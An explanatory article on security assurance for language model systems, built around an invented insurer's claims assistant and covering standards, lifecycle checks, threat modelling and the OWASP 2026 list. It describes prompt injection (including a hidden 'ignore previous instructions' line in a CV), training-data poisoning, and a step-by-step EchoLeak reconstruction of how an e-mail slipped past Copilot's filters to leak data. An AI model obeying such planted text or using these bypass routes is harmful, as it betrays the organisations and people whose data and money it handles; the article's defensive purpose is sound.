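# AI assurance programmes inside organisations: vulnerability assessment and security by design in language model development

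## What an AI assurance programme is

An AI assurance programme consists of the checks, owners and records an organisation uses to find and fix security weaknesses in its language model systems and to show others that it has done so. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Organisations usually combine the model with prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and other software, and together these form a language model system.

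The claims assistant, an invented example, is such a system. An insurer built it by fine-tuning an open-weight model (training it further) on 40,000 past cases. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, for anyone to download. The assistant reads customers' e-mails and attachments, searches the insurer's policy documents, drafts replies and can approve payments of up to £200.

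Assurance means producing evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about a system, here a claim about its security. This follows a definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses the phrase "grounds for justified confidence" and ties assurance to specific claims. NIST's *System Assurance* entry requires much more, namely justified confidence that the system works as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Nobody can honestly offer that for a language model system, so the wording of the claim matters a great deal. A programmer can verify that "no single payment by the claims assistant exceeds £200" by reading and testing a few lines of ordinary code. Whether "no outsider can talk the claims assistant into a payment it should refuse" depends on the model's response to every e-mail that anyone might write. "The claims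 assistant is secure" is too vague for any evidence to support or refute.

Security by design means deciding on a system's security requirements and limits before anyone builds it, rather than adding protections afterwards. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires the organisation to document the security risks while it is still deciding whether to create the system. At the insurer, somebody would have to ask, before any code exists, whether software that reads mail from strangers should approve payments.

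An insurer assessing such a programme needs to know what weaknesses the checks find, how much harder they make attacks, and whether running them early makes repairs cheaper or wins customers.

### The parts of the system and who holds them

Suppose a customer writes that a burst pipe has ruined a rug, and attaches a plumber's invoice. Ordinary software receives the e-mail, extracts the text of the invoice and looks up the relevant passages of the policy. It combines these with the system prompt, which contains the insurer's standing instructions, and sends the model one long text. The model may continue that text with a draft reply or with a request, in a fixed format, to pay £140. If it requests a payment, another piece of ordinary software, called a tool, compares the amount with the limit and passes the payment on. Permissions determine which accounts and records the tool can reach. An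 attacker could start from the model file, the 40,000 cases, the document store, the e-mail itself or the account the tool runs under.

Three roles divide the responsibility for these parts. The model developer trains the original model, the system builder connects it to prompts, data and tools, and the operator runs the resulting system day to day. ETSI defines the roles slightly differently. Its "developer" is anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, and it adds a "data custodian", who controls the permissions and integrity of the data. It also allows one organisation to hold several roles. The insurer builds and operates its system, acts as custodian of its own case files, and has done some of the model developer's work by fine-tuning the model.

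The roles matter because they determine who can fix which weaknesses. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written by Sotiropoulos for the UK government, describes several arrangements, including a small retailer whose shopping chatbot calls another company's model over an API (an interface that lets one program use another). The retailer can rewrite its prompts and restrict the chatbot's tools, but if the weakness is in the model, it can only complain to the provider or switch to another. An insurer with its own copy of a model can retrain it, though the copy still inherits whatever went into the original training.

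### Security, reliability and safety

An assistant is unreliable if it misreads a blurred invoice, unsafe if it gives a customer dangerous advice about a gas leak, and insecure if a fraudster can write an e-mail that makes it pay for a non-existent rug.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. The paper illustrates the difference with the example of sending a message. A sender worried about noise on the line can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check whether anything has changed. This works well against noise but fails completely against an attacker who alters the message, because she can compute a new checksum for the altered version. To guard against her, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

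Because of the same difference, average failure rates are poor evidence of security. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may be one that an attacker can trigger every time. At that accidental rate, a million ordinary e-mails to the claims assistant would produce about one wrong payment, a loss of at most £200. A fraudster who has found the right wording could send fifty e-mails and collect up to £10,000, and the assistant's measured reliability on ordinary e-mails would still be excellent.

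Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security by what needs protecting rather than by intent. Safety keeps the system from harming the world, and security keeps outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. Both approaches usually give the same answer, but they can differ when a fraudster gets the assistant to write a convincing letter in the insurer's style and uses it to deceive a pensioner. For Lin and colleagues, this is a security matter because the intent is hostile. For Qi and colleagues, it is a safety matter because the victim is outside the system, unless the insurer had a rule against such letters, in which case the fraudster has also broken a protection of the system. Qi and colleagues found no consensus among researchers, some of whom treat security as part of safety while others do the reverse. An organisation can manage without a consensus as long as it writes down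 its own security requirements.

It needs them anyway, because a vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system break its security requirements. (NIST's *vulnerability* entry also includes broader definitions that count weaknesses an accident might trigger.) A vulnerability assessment is a planned search for vulnerabilities that produces a ranked list of findings. At the insurer, a way to obtain £200 without a claim would rank well above a way to make the assistant reveal its system prompt, provided the prompt contains nothing secret. NIST's *vulnerability assessment* entry adds a purpose that organisations easily forget: confirming that a protection is adequate after it is put in place.

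### Why ordinary software security is necessary but insufficient

The claims assistant runs on servers, depends on other people's code and has administrators with passwords. An attacker who steals one of those passwords does not need a technique specific to language models. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025), a paper on Google's own practice, therefore treats much of the work as an extension of what software companies already do. Language models also have three properties that cause problems the older methods do not cover.

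**Instructions and data share one channel.** Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as material to judge, but the model may act on the hidden line because it receives the CV and the recruiter's request in the same stream of text.

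Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form field and a poorly written website runs it. Web programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the entry as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens before it. Developers can train a model to give priority to the system prompt, or mark the untrusted passages, but these measures only make an attack harder and don't create a boundary. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, which OWASP, a software security foundation, ranks first among risks to language model applications. His argument is based on how current models work and might not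 apply to a different kind of model, but an insurer choosing software today has to plan as if he is right.

**Outputs vary between runs.** Most systems choose each token with some deliberate randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Several papers report that the same input can give different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token. One of them, *GYROval* (2026), describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions.

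The variation arises because computers round numbers, so the sum of many numbers depends very slightly on the order in which they are added. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how that order changes when a server processes a request in a batch with others. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit determines which one is chosen, and everything after that token can differ too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that the computation may be repeatable for a given batch. However, users can't control whose requests share the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 completions were identical when it used software that gives the same result whatever the batch, so this source of variation can be eliminated.

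Because a model's responses vary, a tester can conclude little from a few clean results. An attack that works on average once in fifty attempts has about a two in three chance of failing twenty times in a row. A perfectly repeatable model would not solve the problem either because, as Grzelak and colleagues note, tests on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on a different, carefully crafted input.

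**An application's behaviour can change even when its code has not.** A company chooses when to update an ordinary software library, but providers of hosted models update weights, safety policies and servers behind an unchanged address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes. The paper uses the term "behavioural drift" for unintended changes that break what an application relies on, and cites accidental routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. System prompts can change too. In three incidents in 2025, rogue employees or bad updates introduced altered system prompts into the live version of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

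Outsiders can estimate how common this is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model endpoints (the addresses that customers' programs call) every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities that the models gave to a single token. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total. Thirty-four of the suspected changes involved open-weight models, where a customer might have expected the published file to stay the same. The changes remain suspected because the evidence is statistical and the two hosting companies whose replies the paper reports would not share details, though one said that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot show which changes matter to customers.

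The insurer can run its own copy of the model so that it isn't replaced without notice. The model's behaviour will still change when a colleague uploads a revised policy document, because that document becomes part of the model's input.

### Google's four assurance functions

Grzelak and colleagues describe how Google organises the checking of its defences. Four functions look for problems, and a fifth activity, remediation, fixes the ones they find.

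Threat intelligence studies who the attackers are, what they want and which techniques they use. In red teaming, people or programs test a system by acting as attackers and adapting to what they find. At Google, red teaming covers infrastructure and working procedures as well as models, and it also tests whether the defenders notice the attacks. Vulnerability management scans continuously for known weaknesses, including in the systems that hold training data and run training. Detection and response deals with attacks that have already got past the defences, by watching for suspicious activity, containing it and investigating it.

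The arrangement is valuable because of what the functions pass to one another. At the insurer, for example, threat intelligence (which a company of that size would probably buy in) reports that fraudsters have begun hiding instructions in invoices. The red team builds such an invoice, sends it to the claims assistant and gets a payment approved without setting off an alarm. Vulnerability management turns the invoice into an automatic test, while detection and response adds an alert for payments of that pattern. Now that automated checks cover the known trick, the red team can look for new ones. The paper is less specific about what detection and response gives the other functions beyond its contribution to remediation, but the red team could clearly use a record of a real attack in its next exercise.

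The scheme leaves out risk assessment, risk management and security policy, as Grzelak and colleagues state, so none of its four functions covers deciding which risks the organisation will accept. They define security assurance as confidence that controls enforce the organisation's security policies. If the insurer's security policy doesn't cover payments prompted by strangers, a programme can therefore do everything in the paper and report no problem. The paper is good evidence of how a large company divides the labour, but it gives no figures for weaknesses found or attacks prevented, so it doesn't show how well the division works.

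Prompt injection makes the last step, remediation, particularly difficult. Grzelak and colleagues expect remediation to address each finding permanently, which is reasonable when a flawed library has a patch. But an automatic test built from one malicious invoice catches that invoice and perhaps close variants, and David C warns that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. He compares the model to a deputy with its own powers whom a less powerful outsider can always confuse. If he is right, the insurer can change what the assistant may do so that a stranger's text can never trigger a payment, but it cannot permanently prevent the model from being persuaded.

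## Lifecycle stages, required checks and who owns them

Google's four functions divide assurance by kind of work, but they don't specify when in a system's life each check should happen or who may halt the project if a check fails. The insurer made some of its most important choices before a red team had anything to test. It picked an open-weight model, gathered 40,000 case files and decided to let the resulting system pay people.

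### Thirty-two stages and the rule that separates them

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a system into 32 stages in four layers. The data layer has six stages, from sourcing and cleaning to labelling and recording where the data came from. The model layer has nine, which include acquiring a model, training it further, compressing it, attacking it in tests and signing the file so that others can verify it. The distribution layer has five, covering the storage of the finished model, the software it depends on and its updates. The application layer has twelve, from servers and document search to tool permissions and decommissioning.

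Most lifecycle frameworks follow the order in which engineers work. Batzolis and colleagues instead start a new stage where the security concerns change because of who could attack, which artefact (such as a dataset or model file) is exposed, or how attackers would get access. They distinguish four groups of attackers. Outsiders have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for example by planting text on public web pages that a model developer will later collect. Insiders label data or rate a model's answers. Intermediaries run model-sharing sites or maintain code libraries. End users abuse an interface they are entitled to use. The insurer's fraudster, who only has to send an e-mail, belongs to this last group.

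The worked example separates fine-tuning from preference training, which several earlier frameworks treat as one stage. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from pairs of a request and a good answer. In preference training, people rank alternative answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, often using a second model, called a reward model, that predicts the rankings. An attacker must get bad pairs into the dataset to poison fine-tuning, but must falsify rankings as a rater or tamper with the reward model to poison preference training.

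The two attacks call for different checks. Suppose a dishonest claims handler plants 200 cases among the insurer's 40,000, each showing a payment made without an invoice. A random sample of 500 cases would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, although the reader would still have to recognise it. If the insurer later asked handlers to choose between pairs of draft replies, and one handler always chose the draft agreeing to pay, that sample would not reveal it. The insurer would have to compare his choices with his colleagues'.

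Compression, feedback collection and retirement are easy to forget. A model that behaves well at full precision may behave differently after engineers compress it to run on cheaper hardware, so a test of the uncompressed version may miss the problem. Customer feedback from the live system can become training data for the next version, which lets end users add to a dataset they can't access. After a model is retired, its weights may still contain extractable data, forgotten API keys may still work, and an attacker may be able to register the model's name for his own file.

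Batzolis and colleagues derived all this from earlier frameworks, published attacks and regulations, and measured nothing themselves. They call their boundary rule a guide rather than a formal procedure, and they present three attacks, drawn from real incidents or research, as illustrations rather than validation. An insurer can use the list to find stages that nobody owns, but there is no evidence yet that organisations using all 32 suffer fewer breaches.

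### What ETSI and NIST ask for

ETSI's standard grew out of joint guidelines for secure AI development that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in November 2023. The guidelines covered four phases, from design to operation. In 2024, the *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a consultation by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), proposed a voluntary code based on them. The UK government published the resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, with 13 principles and a fifth phase for a system's end of life. ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification that April and, after consulting national standards bodies in more than 30 countries, adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025.

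The standard, EN 304 223, keeps the 13 principles and the five phases (design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life). In its provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI requires developers and system operators to give a system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of those permissions. They must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, even if its developer has published good results. Developers must publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) for each model component they share, so that recipients can detect any alteration. An organisation that decommissions a model must involve the data custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration.

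Some provisions that look essential for a language model system are only recommendations, including that developers log changes to system prompts and test a major update as if it were a new model. An insurer that meets only the mandatory provisions could still leave large gaps.

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extend NIST's general framework for secure software, the SSDF, to AI models. They address organisations that produce models, those that build systems on them and those that buy the systems. Several of their tasks concern the claims assistant directly:

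- Analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before training on it.
- Keep model weights separate from training data and restrict access to both.
- Retest a model after retraining it or adding new data sources.
- Set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version.

Booth and colleagues describe the document as a starting point rather than a checklist, and they leave deployment and operation out of scope. The insurer would therefore need ETSI or another source for most of what happens once customers start writing in. The document is more useful than ETSI on contracts, because it suggests that a buyer and its suppliers agree which party performs each task and how that party will prove it has done so.

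None of these documents binds a private company unless a law, a customer or the company itself requires it. They are also at different stages of revision. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. On the page that accompanies the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), ministers promised to bring the Code into line with ETSI's text, but the page showed no update by May 2026. NIST wrote its AI document in response to an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, yet NIST still listed it as final in March 2026. In December 2025, NIST released a draft update of the parent framework, the *Secure Software Development Framework*, for comment, with added practices for reliable updates and continuous improvement. NIST planned to finish it by the end of March 2026, but in April the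 newest entry on the framework's page was still the draft.

### Cybersecurity duties in the EU AI Act

Unlike the standards, the EU AI Act is law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against poisoned data and inputs crafted to mislead the model. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and protect the models. Batzolis and colleagues list related duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and incident reporting, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

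The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk duties would probably not apply to the claims assistant even if the insurer had customers in the EU, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not handling household claims.

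ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents EN 304 223 as support for the Act's cybersecurity provisions. A separate committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards that will underpin the Act, so conforming to EN 304 223 doesn't prove that an organisation complies with the law.

### Early decisions and late evidence

Batzolis and colleagues assigned provisions from the Act, NIST's AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI) to lifecycle stages. They then sorted 33 of them into "decision-shaping" provisions, which govern choices such as which data to collect, and "evidence-producing" ones, which require documents, logs or reports. Ten of the eleven provisions in the data and model layers were decision-shaping, while all 22 from the handover to distribution onwards were evidence-producing.

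They conclude that an organisation can satisfy every later requirement even if nobody has checked its early choices. Those choices are also the hardest to undo, because poisoned data or corrupt preference training changes the model's weights. Deleting a bad line from a system prompt takes a minute, but removing what a model learned from 200 planted cases may require retraining it.

The split is probably less clean than it appears from the numbers. Batzolis and colleagues use data selection and alignment strategy as examples of decision-shaping matters, and both occur early by definition, so the sorting itself produces some of the pattern. The count is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which describes the Act's rules for general-purpose models as evidence-producing but places two of them in the first two layers, where the count allows for only one evidence-producing rule.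 They also describe enforcement in those layers as absent, which is an overstatement because the Act makes providers of high-risk systems answerable for data governance too. They acknowledge that the mapping is open to interpretation and that other analysts might place some provisions elsewhere.

Even a weaker version of the finding is reason enough for an assurance programme to require that teams record early decisions and that someone else accept the record before work continues. No outside body checks what a data team hands to a model team, as Batzolis and colleagues point out, so the insurer has to do it. Before fine-tuning, the record would state where the 40,000 cases came from, who could edit them and what the team removed. Booth and colleagues add that developers should document which data have no known origin.

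A dataset can be bad even if its record is complete. The record is most useful after a problem is found. If the insurer discovers that one handler planted cases, it can use the record to check whether those cases reached the model and retrain without them.

The insurer can do much less about decisions made by the original developer of its open-weight model, who may have published little about the training data. ETSI requires an operator that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and put mitigating controls in place. The insurer's most useful control would be one that works whatever the model has learned, such as the payment limit.

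### Stages and owners for the claims assistant

ETSI assigns its principles to types of organisation, so the insurer still has to name the person responsible for the "system operator" duties. In July 2026 the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, two non-profit security bodies, updated a guide that connects the practices in NIST's software framework to organisational roles and to the artefacts that can demonstrate them. The guide is intended for software developers, customers and assessors (CIS and SAFECode, 2026). The table applies the same approach to the claims assistant and adds a person with authority to stop the work.

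| Stage | Check | Evidence produced | Owner | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Does software that reads strangers' e-mails need to approve payments? | Signed record of reasons, risks and rejected options | Head of claims | Chief risk officer |
| Case files | Who could edit each batch, and does a random sample look genuine? | Source record, sample results, list of unknowns | Claims data manager | Data protection officer |
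| Downloaded model | Does the file match the developer's hash and pass the insurer's own tests? | Hash comparison, test report | Machine learning lead | Head of security |
| Fine-tuned model | Does the exact file that will run pass the security tests? | Test report that names the file version | Machine learning lead | Head of security |
| Tools and permissions | Can the assistant's account do anything beyond its task, or pay more than £200? | List of permissions, test results | Payments engineer | Finance director |
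| Release | Does the system meet its written conditions? | Signed release decision | Product manager | Head of security |
| Live running | Do payments or replies depart from the usual pattern? | Logs, alerts, notes of action taken | Operations lead | Duty claims manager |
| Change to prompt, model or policy documents | Do known attacks still fail? | Change log, repeated test results | Product manager | Head of security |
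| Retirement | Has the team deleted old weights and case copies and cancelled the keys? | Deletion record, list of cancelled keys | Operations lead | Claims data manager |

In every row, the owner and the person who can stop the work are different people, because an owner who has promised a launch date has a reason to accept a weak result. Booth and colleagues similarly ask for a qualified design reviewer who took no part in the design.

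While the assistant is live, someone on duty must always have the authority to stop it. If a fraudster finds wording that gets false claims paid on a Saturday night, the duty claims manager needs to be able to switch off payments without waiting for the head of security, and preferably without switching off draft replies. Booth and colleagues suggest being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue by other means, so the insurer must keep enough staff who can settle claims by hand. A manager who knows that switching off the assistant will leave 900 customers without an answer may hesitate for too long.

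At retirement, stopping the work means delaying the deletion, which the claims data manager might do while a disputed payment still depends on the logs.

The table doesn't include how often to repeat the checks on the live system. ETSI and the UK Code use words such as "regularly", which Sotiropoulos interprets according to risk, as continuous, daily or weekly checks for high-risk cases and quarterly or yearly checks for low-risk ones. Payments to strangers deserve daily checks, while a yearly review may be enough for the list of people who can edit old case files.

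### An order of introduction for a small team

Neither ETSI nor Booth and colleagues say how many people this work requires or how many organisations do it. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its 2024 consultation endorsed its plans and that support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The respondents chose to take part, and the figures measure approval, so they don't show how many organisations actually test a model before deployment.

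A small team cannot start on every check at once. Batzolis and colleagues add 12 operational functions and nine governance categories to their 32 stages, which makes 53 points to examine, and they acknowledge that this is a lot. They suggest starting with only the four layers and the handovers between them, then adding 13 stages that other frameworks neglect, and adopting the rest as the organisation matures. A team that follows this order gets an overview of the lifecycle before it gets any protection. Booth and colleagues assign priority ratings to their tasks, but still rate 21 of the 48 as high priority.

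Suppose the insurer has two engineers and a security specialist for one day a week, and the claims assistant is already running. A sensible order would be:

1. **Name the owners and list the parts.** This costs an afternoon or two, and nobody can check a document store that nobody knows about.
2. **Cut permissions and add a switch for payments.** These measures limit the loss even if the model is poisoned or an attacker persuades it.
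3. **Keep logs and a version to return to.** Without them, the team can't tell what an attacker did or restore a system it trusts.
4. **Record and sample the case files before the next training run.** After the run, any mistake will be in the weights.
5. **Collect known attacks and repeat them after every change.** The repeated attacks show whether an old weakness has returned.
6. **Pay independent testers.** They come late because they are expensive, and they would otherwise spend their first days reporting an account with too many permissions.

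Model signing, a full bill of materials and the remaining stages can follow.

The order puts cheap measures first, unless a later step would be impossible to reverse. It is based on judgement, since no study has compared it with another order. Data comes fourth, despite the emphasis on early decisions, because those decisions have already been made for a running system and reading old case files will not stop a payment tonight. If the insurer had not yet fine-tuned the model, the case files should move up to second place, and the first step would be to decide whether the assistant should approve payments at all.

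## Threat modelling and design choices that limit damage

The insurer needs a threat model to decide whether the claims assistant should approve payments, and within what limits. A threat model is a written account of what the insurer is protecting, who might attack it, how they could reach it and what limits the damage. A few people who know the system can draft one in an afternoon, and they need to revise it whenever the assistant gets a new tool or data source.

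### From assets to ranked routes

The team starts by listing what an attacker could take or damage. The payment account is the obvious asset, but the insurer also holds addresses, bank details and lists of valuables, which together would help a burglar. The list also includes the fine-tuned weights, which may contain details from the 40,000 cases, and the payment logs, which are needed to reconstruct a fraud.

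The team then maps how data moves from the incoming e-mail through the policy search and the model to the reply or the payment tool. Minor flows matter too, because if handlers save customers' letters in the same store as the policy documents, a search months later can return a customer's text that looks like the insurer's own.

The team marks each place on the drawing where trusted and untrusted text meet. In the claims assistant, they meet in the text that the software assembles for the model. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart, so the team must treat everything it writes after reading an e-mail as untrusted too, even a neatly formatted request to pay £140.

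Next, the team names the attackers and their goals. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by their access, much as Batzolis and colleagues do, but distinguishes more finely among outsiders. Some can only send prompts, some can send thousands and learn from the answers, and some control outside content that the system will later read. One person can have several kinds of access. The insurer's fraudster controls outside content and wants money. A customer's estranged husband might send the same sort of e-mail to find out her new address.

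The team ranks the routes by how much access each one requires, what an attacker gains per attempt, how often the attempt can be repeated and how soon anyone would notice. The ranking will be rough because the team will rarely have the data to estimate probabilities. A hostile e-mail that triggers a payment ranks first because anyone can send one repeatedly. A dishonest engineer who raises the payment limit could take far more, but he has to get hired first and his change leaves a trace in the code history. The ranking also depends on the design, and the hostile e-mail would rank much lower if the assistant only drafted replies for staff to check. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts threats by type of use as well as by severity.

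Finally, the team chooses controls for the highest-ranked attack routes and records the remaining risk, with the name of the person who accepts it.

### What STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS add

A team that relies on imagination alone will miss things. STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft in 1999, gives it six classes of threat to consider for every box and arrow on the drawing:

- **Spoofing:** a fraudster writes from a forged copy of a customer's address.
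- **Tampering:** someone edits a policy document so that it appears to cover flood damage.
- **Repudiation:** a handler denies approving a payment, and the logs can't show who did.
- **Information disclosure:** a reply to one customer includes another's bank details.
- **Denial of service:** thousands of 300-page attachments keep the assistant busy while real claims wait.
- **Elevation of privilege:** a stranger's text gains the use of the assistant's power to pay.

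STRIDE is older than language models and doesn't cover how an attacker might deceive one. Prompt injection also doesn't fit neatly into a single STRIDE class, since it begins as hostile input and may end as disclosure or elevation of privilege. Which class the team picks hardly matters as long as they record the threat.

MITRE ATLAS adds the detail that STRIDE lacks. It is a public catalogue, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, of tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how they do it) against AI systems, with case studies. A team using STRIDE asks whether anyone could make the assistant disclose data, and can then look up in ATLAS how people have done that to similar systems. Shared names for techniques also help the red team and the people who write alerts confirm they mean the same attack. The team still needs STRIDE's more general questions,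 because a catalogue of known attacks can't include those nobody has seen yet.

### The 2026 OWASP list

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) ranks risks for language model applications in general, which neither STRIDE nor ATLAS does. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the ten entries and how their rankings have changed since the 2025 edition. The examples in the last column apply the entries to the claims assistant.

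| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An invoice contains hidden instructions to pay |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply reveals another customer's claim |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant's account can add new payees |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The downloaded model file contains malicious code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | A handler plants false cases in the training data |
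| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | One sender runs up a huge computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a policy clause and pays because of it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A customer extracts the rules for automatic approval |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A planted document comes up in every policy search |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A mail program loads an image address that the model wrote |

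Earlier editions of the ranking relied on practitioners' judgement. In 2026, their votes still counted for three-quarters, and recorded incidents for the other quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, which could sort 6,639 of the records. The rest, about one in seven, lacked enough detail.

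Unbounded consumption rose furthest, by four places, after OWASP widened it to cover requests that cost the attacker almost nothing but are very expensive for the victim. Excessive agency, giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose three places, supported by both the vote and the incidents. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP broadened its scope. The vote and the incidents differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents.

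They also disagreed about prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP says teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

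The incident data can't confirm either view. Reports could also be few because attackers rarely try, victims don't notice, or whoever files the report classes an injection that leaked data as information disclosure. Nobody knows how many systems or attempts the records come from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. A vulnerability database may hold one entry for a flaw in a product that ten thousand companies use, whether attackers exploited it every day or never, and it will hold none for a fraud that an insurer settled quietly. An organisation therefore shouldn't read the ranks as probabilities. Prompt injection still belongs at the top of the insurer's own list because strangers can send text to a model that can pay them.

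### Designing for a model that attackers can deceive

OWASP's main advice is to assume that attackers will eventually get the model to break its instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) summarises four measures from Steve Wilson, who co-led the OWASP list: read-only tools, the user's own permissions, a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for acts that are hard to reverse. Constantin points out that Wilson is also an executive at a security company. Wilson's advice nevertheless agrees with *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any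 action with harmful consequences.

The claims assistant needs to make payments, so not all its tools can be read-only, but they can be narrow. The insurer can provide a tool that takes a claim number and an amount and can only make that payment, instead of a general connection to the bank.

The most important limit on the assistant's access to data is the user's own permissions. While the assistant handles Mrs Khan's e-mail, the software should let it open Mrs Khan's policy and no one else's. Then even an e-mail that completely deceives the model can't extract a neighbour's bank details. This works only if the insurer knows that the e-mail came from Mrs Khan, so it may have to ask customers to log in and send claims through its website.

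A policy check is ordinary code that inspects each request before a tool carries it out. It has to check more than the tool's name and the amount. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker who plants a message that substitutes another account. The tool and the amount are what the user wanted, and only the recipient is wrong. The insurer can prevent this by having the payment tool ignore any account number in an e-mail and pay only the account already on the customer's record.

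Human approval quickly becomes less effective when people are asked for it too often. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of tired reviewers who approve unsafe actions. A handler who sees 300 requests a day will soon stop reading them. The insurer should reserve approval for cases such as a new bank account or a payment above £200. It should also show the handler the original invoice, because an attacker who has deceived the model may also have shaped the model's summary.

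### EchoLeak and the missing boundary

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their e-mails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single e-mail. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case.

An attacker e-mailed an employee instructions meant for Microsoft's Copilot but worded as a routine request to the employee, so Microsoft's injection detector let the e-mail through. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the e-mail together with internal files. It followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without anyone clicking. Microsoft's filter for removing outside links missed an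 alternative way of writing them. Another rule allowed images only from approved domains, but the attacker got round it by using a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list that would fetch any address.

These protections checked the wording of the e-mail, the format of the link and the name of the domain. None of them kept an outside sender's text away from a system that could read internal files and send information out. Any one of the checks might have stopped this e-mail, but the attacker could keep revising it until it passed them all.

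Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the links and images in question from incoming mail, which closes one route by which data could leave. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. This restores the boundary, but Copilot can then no longer use anything helpful in those messages.

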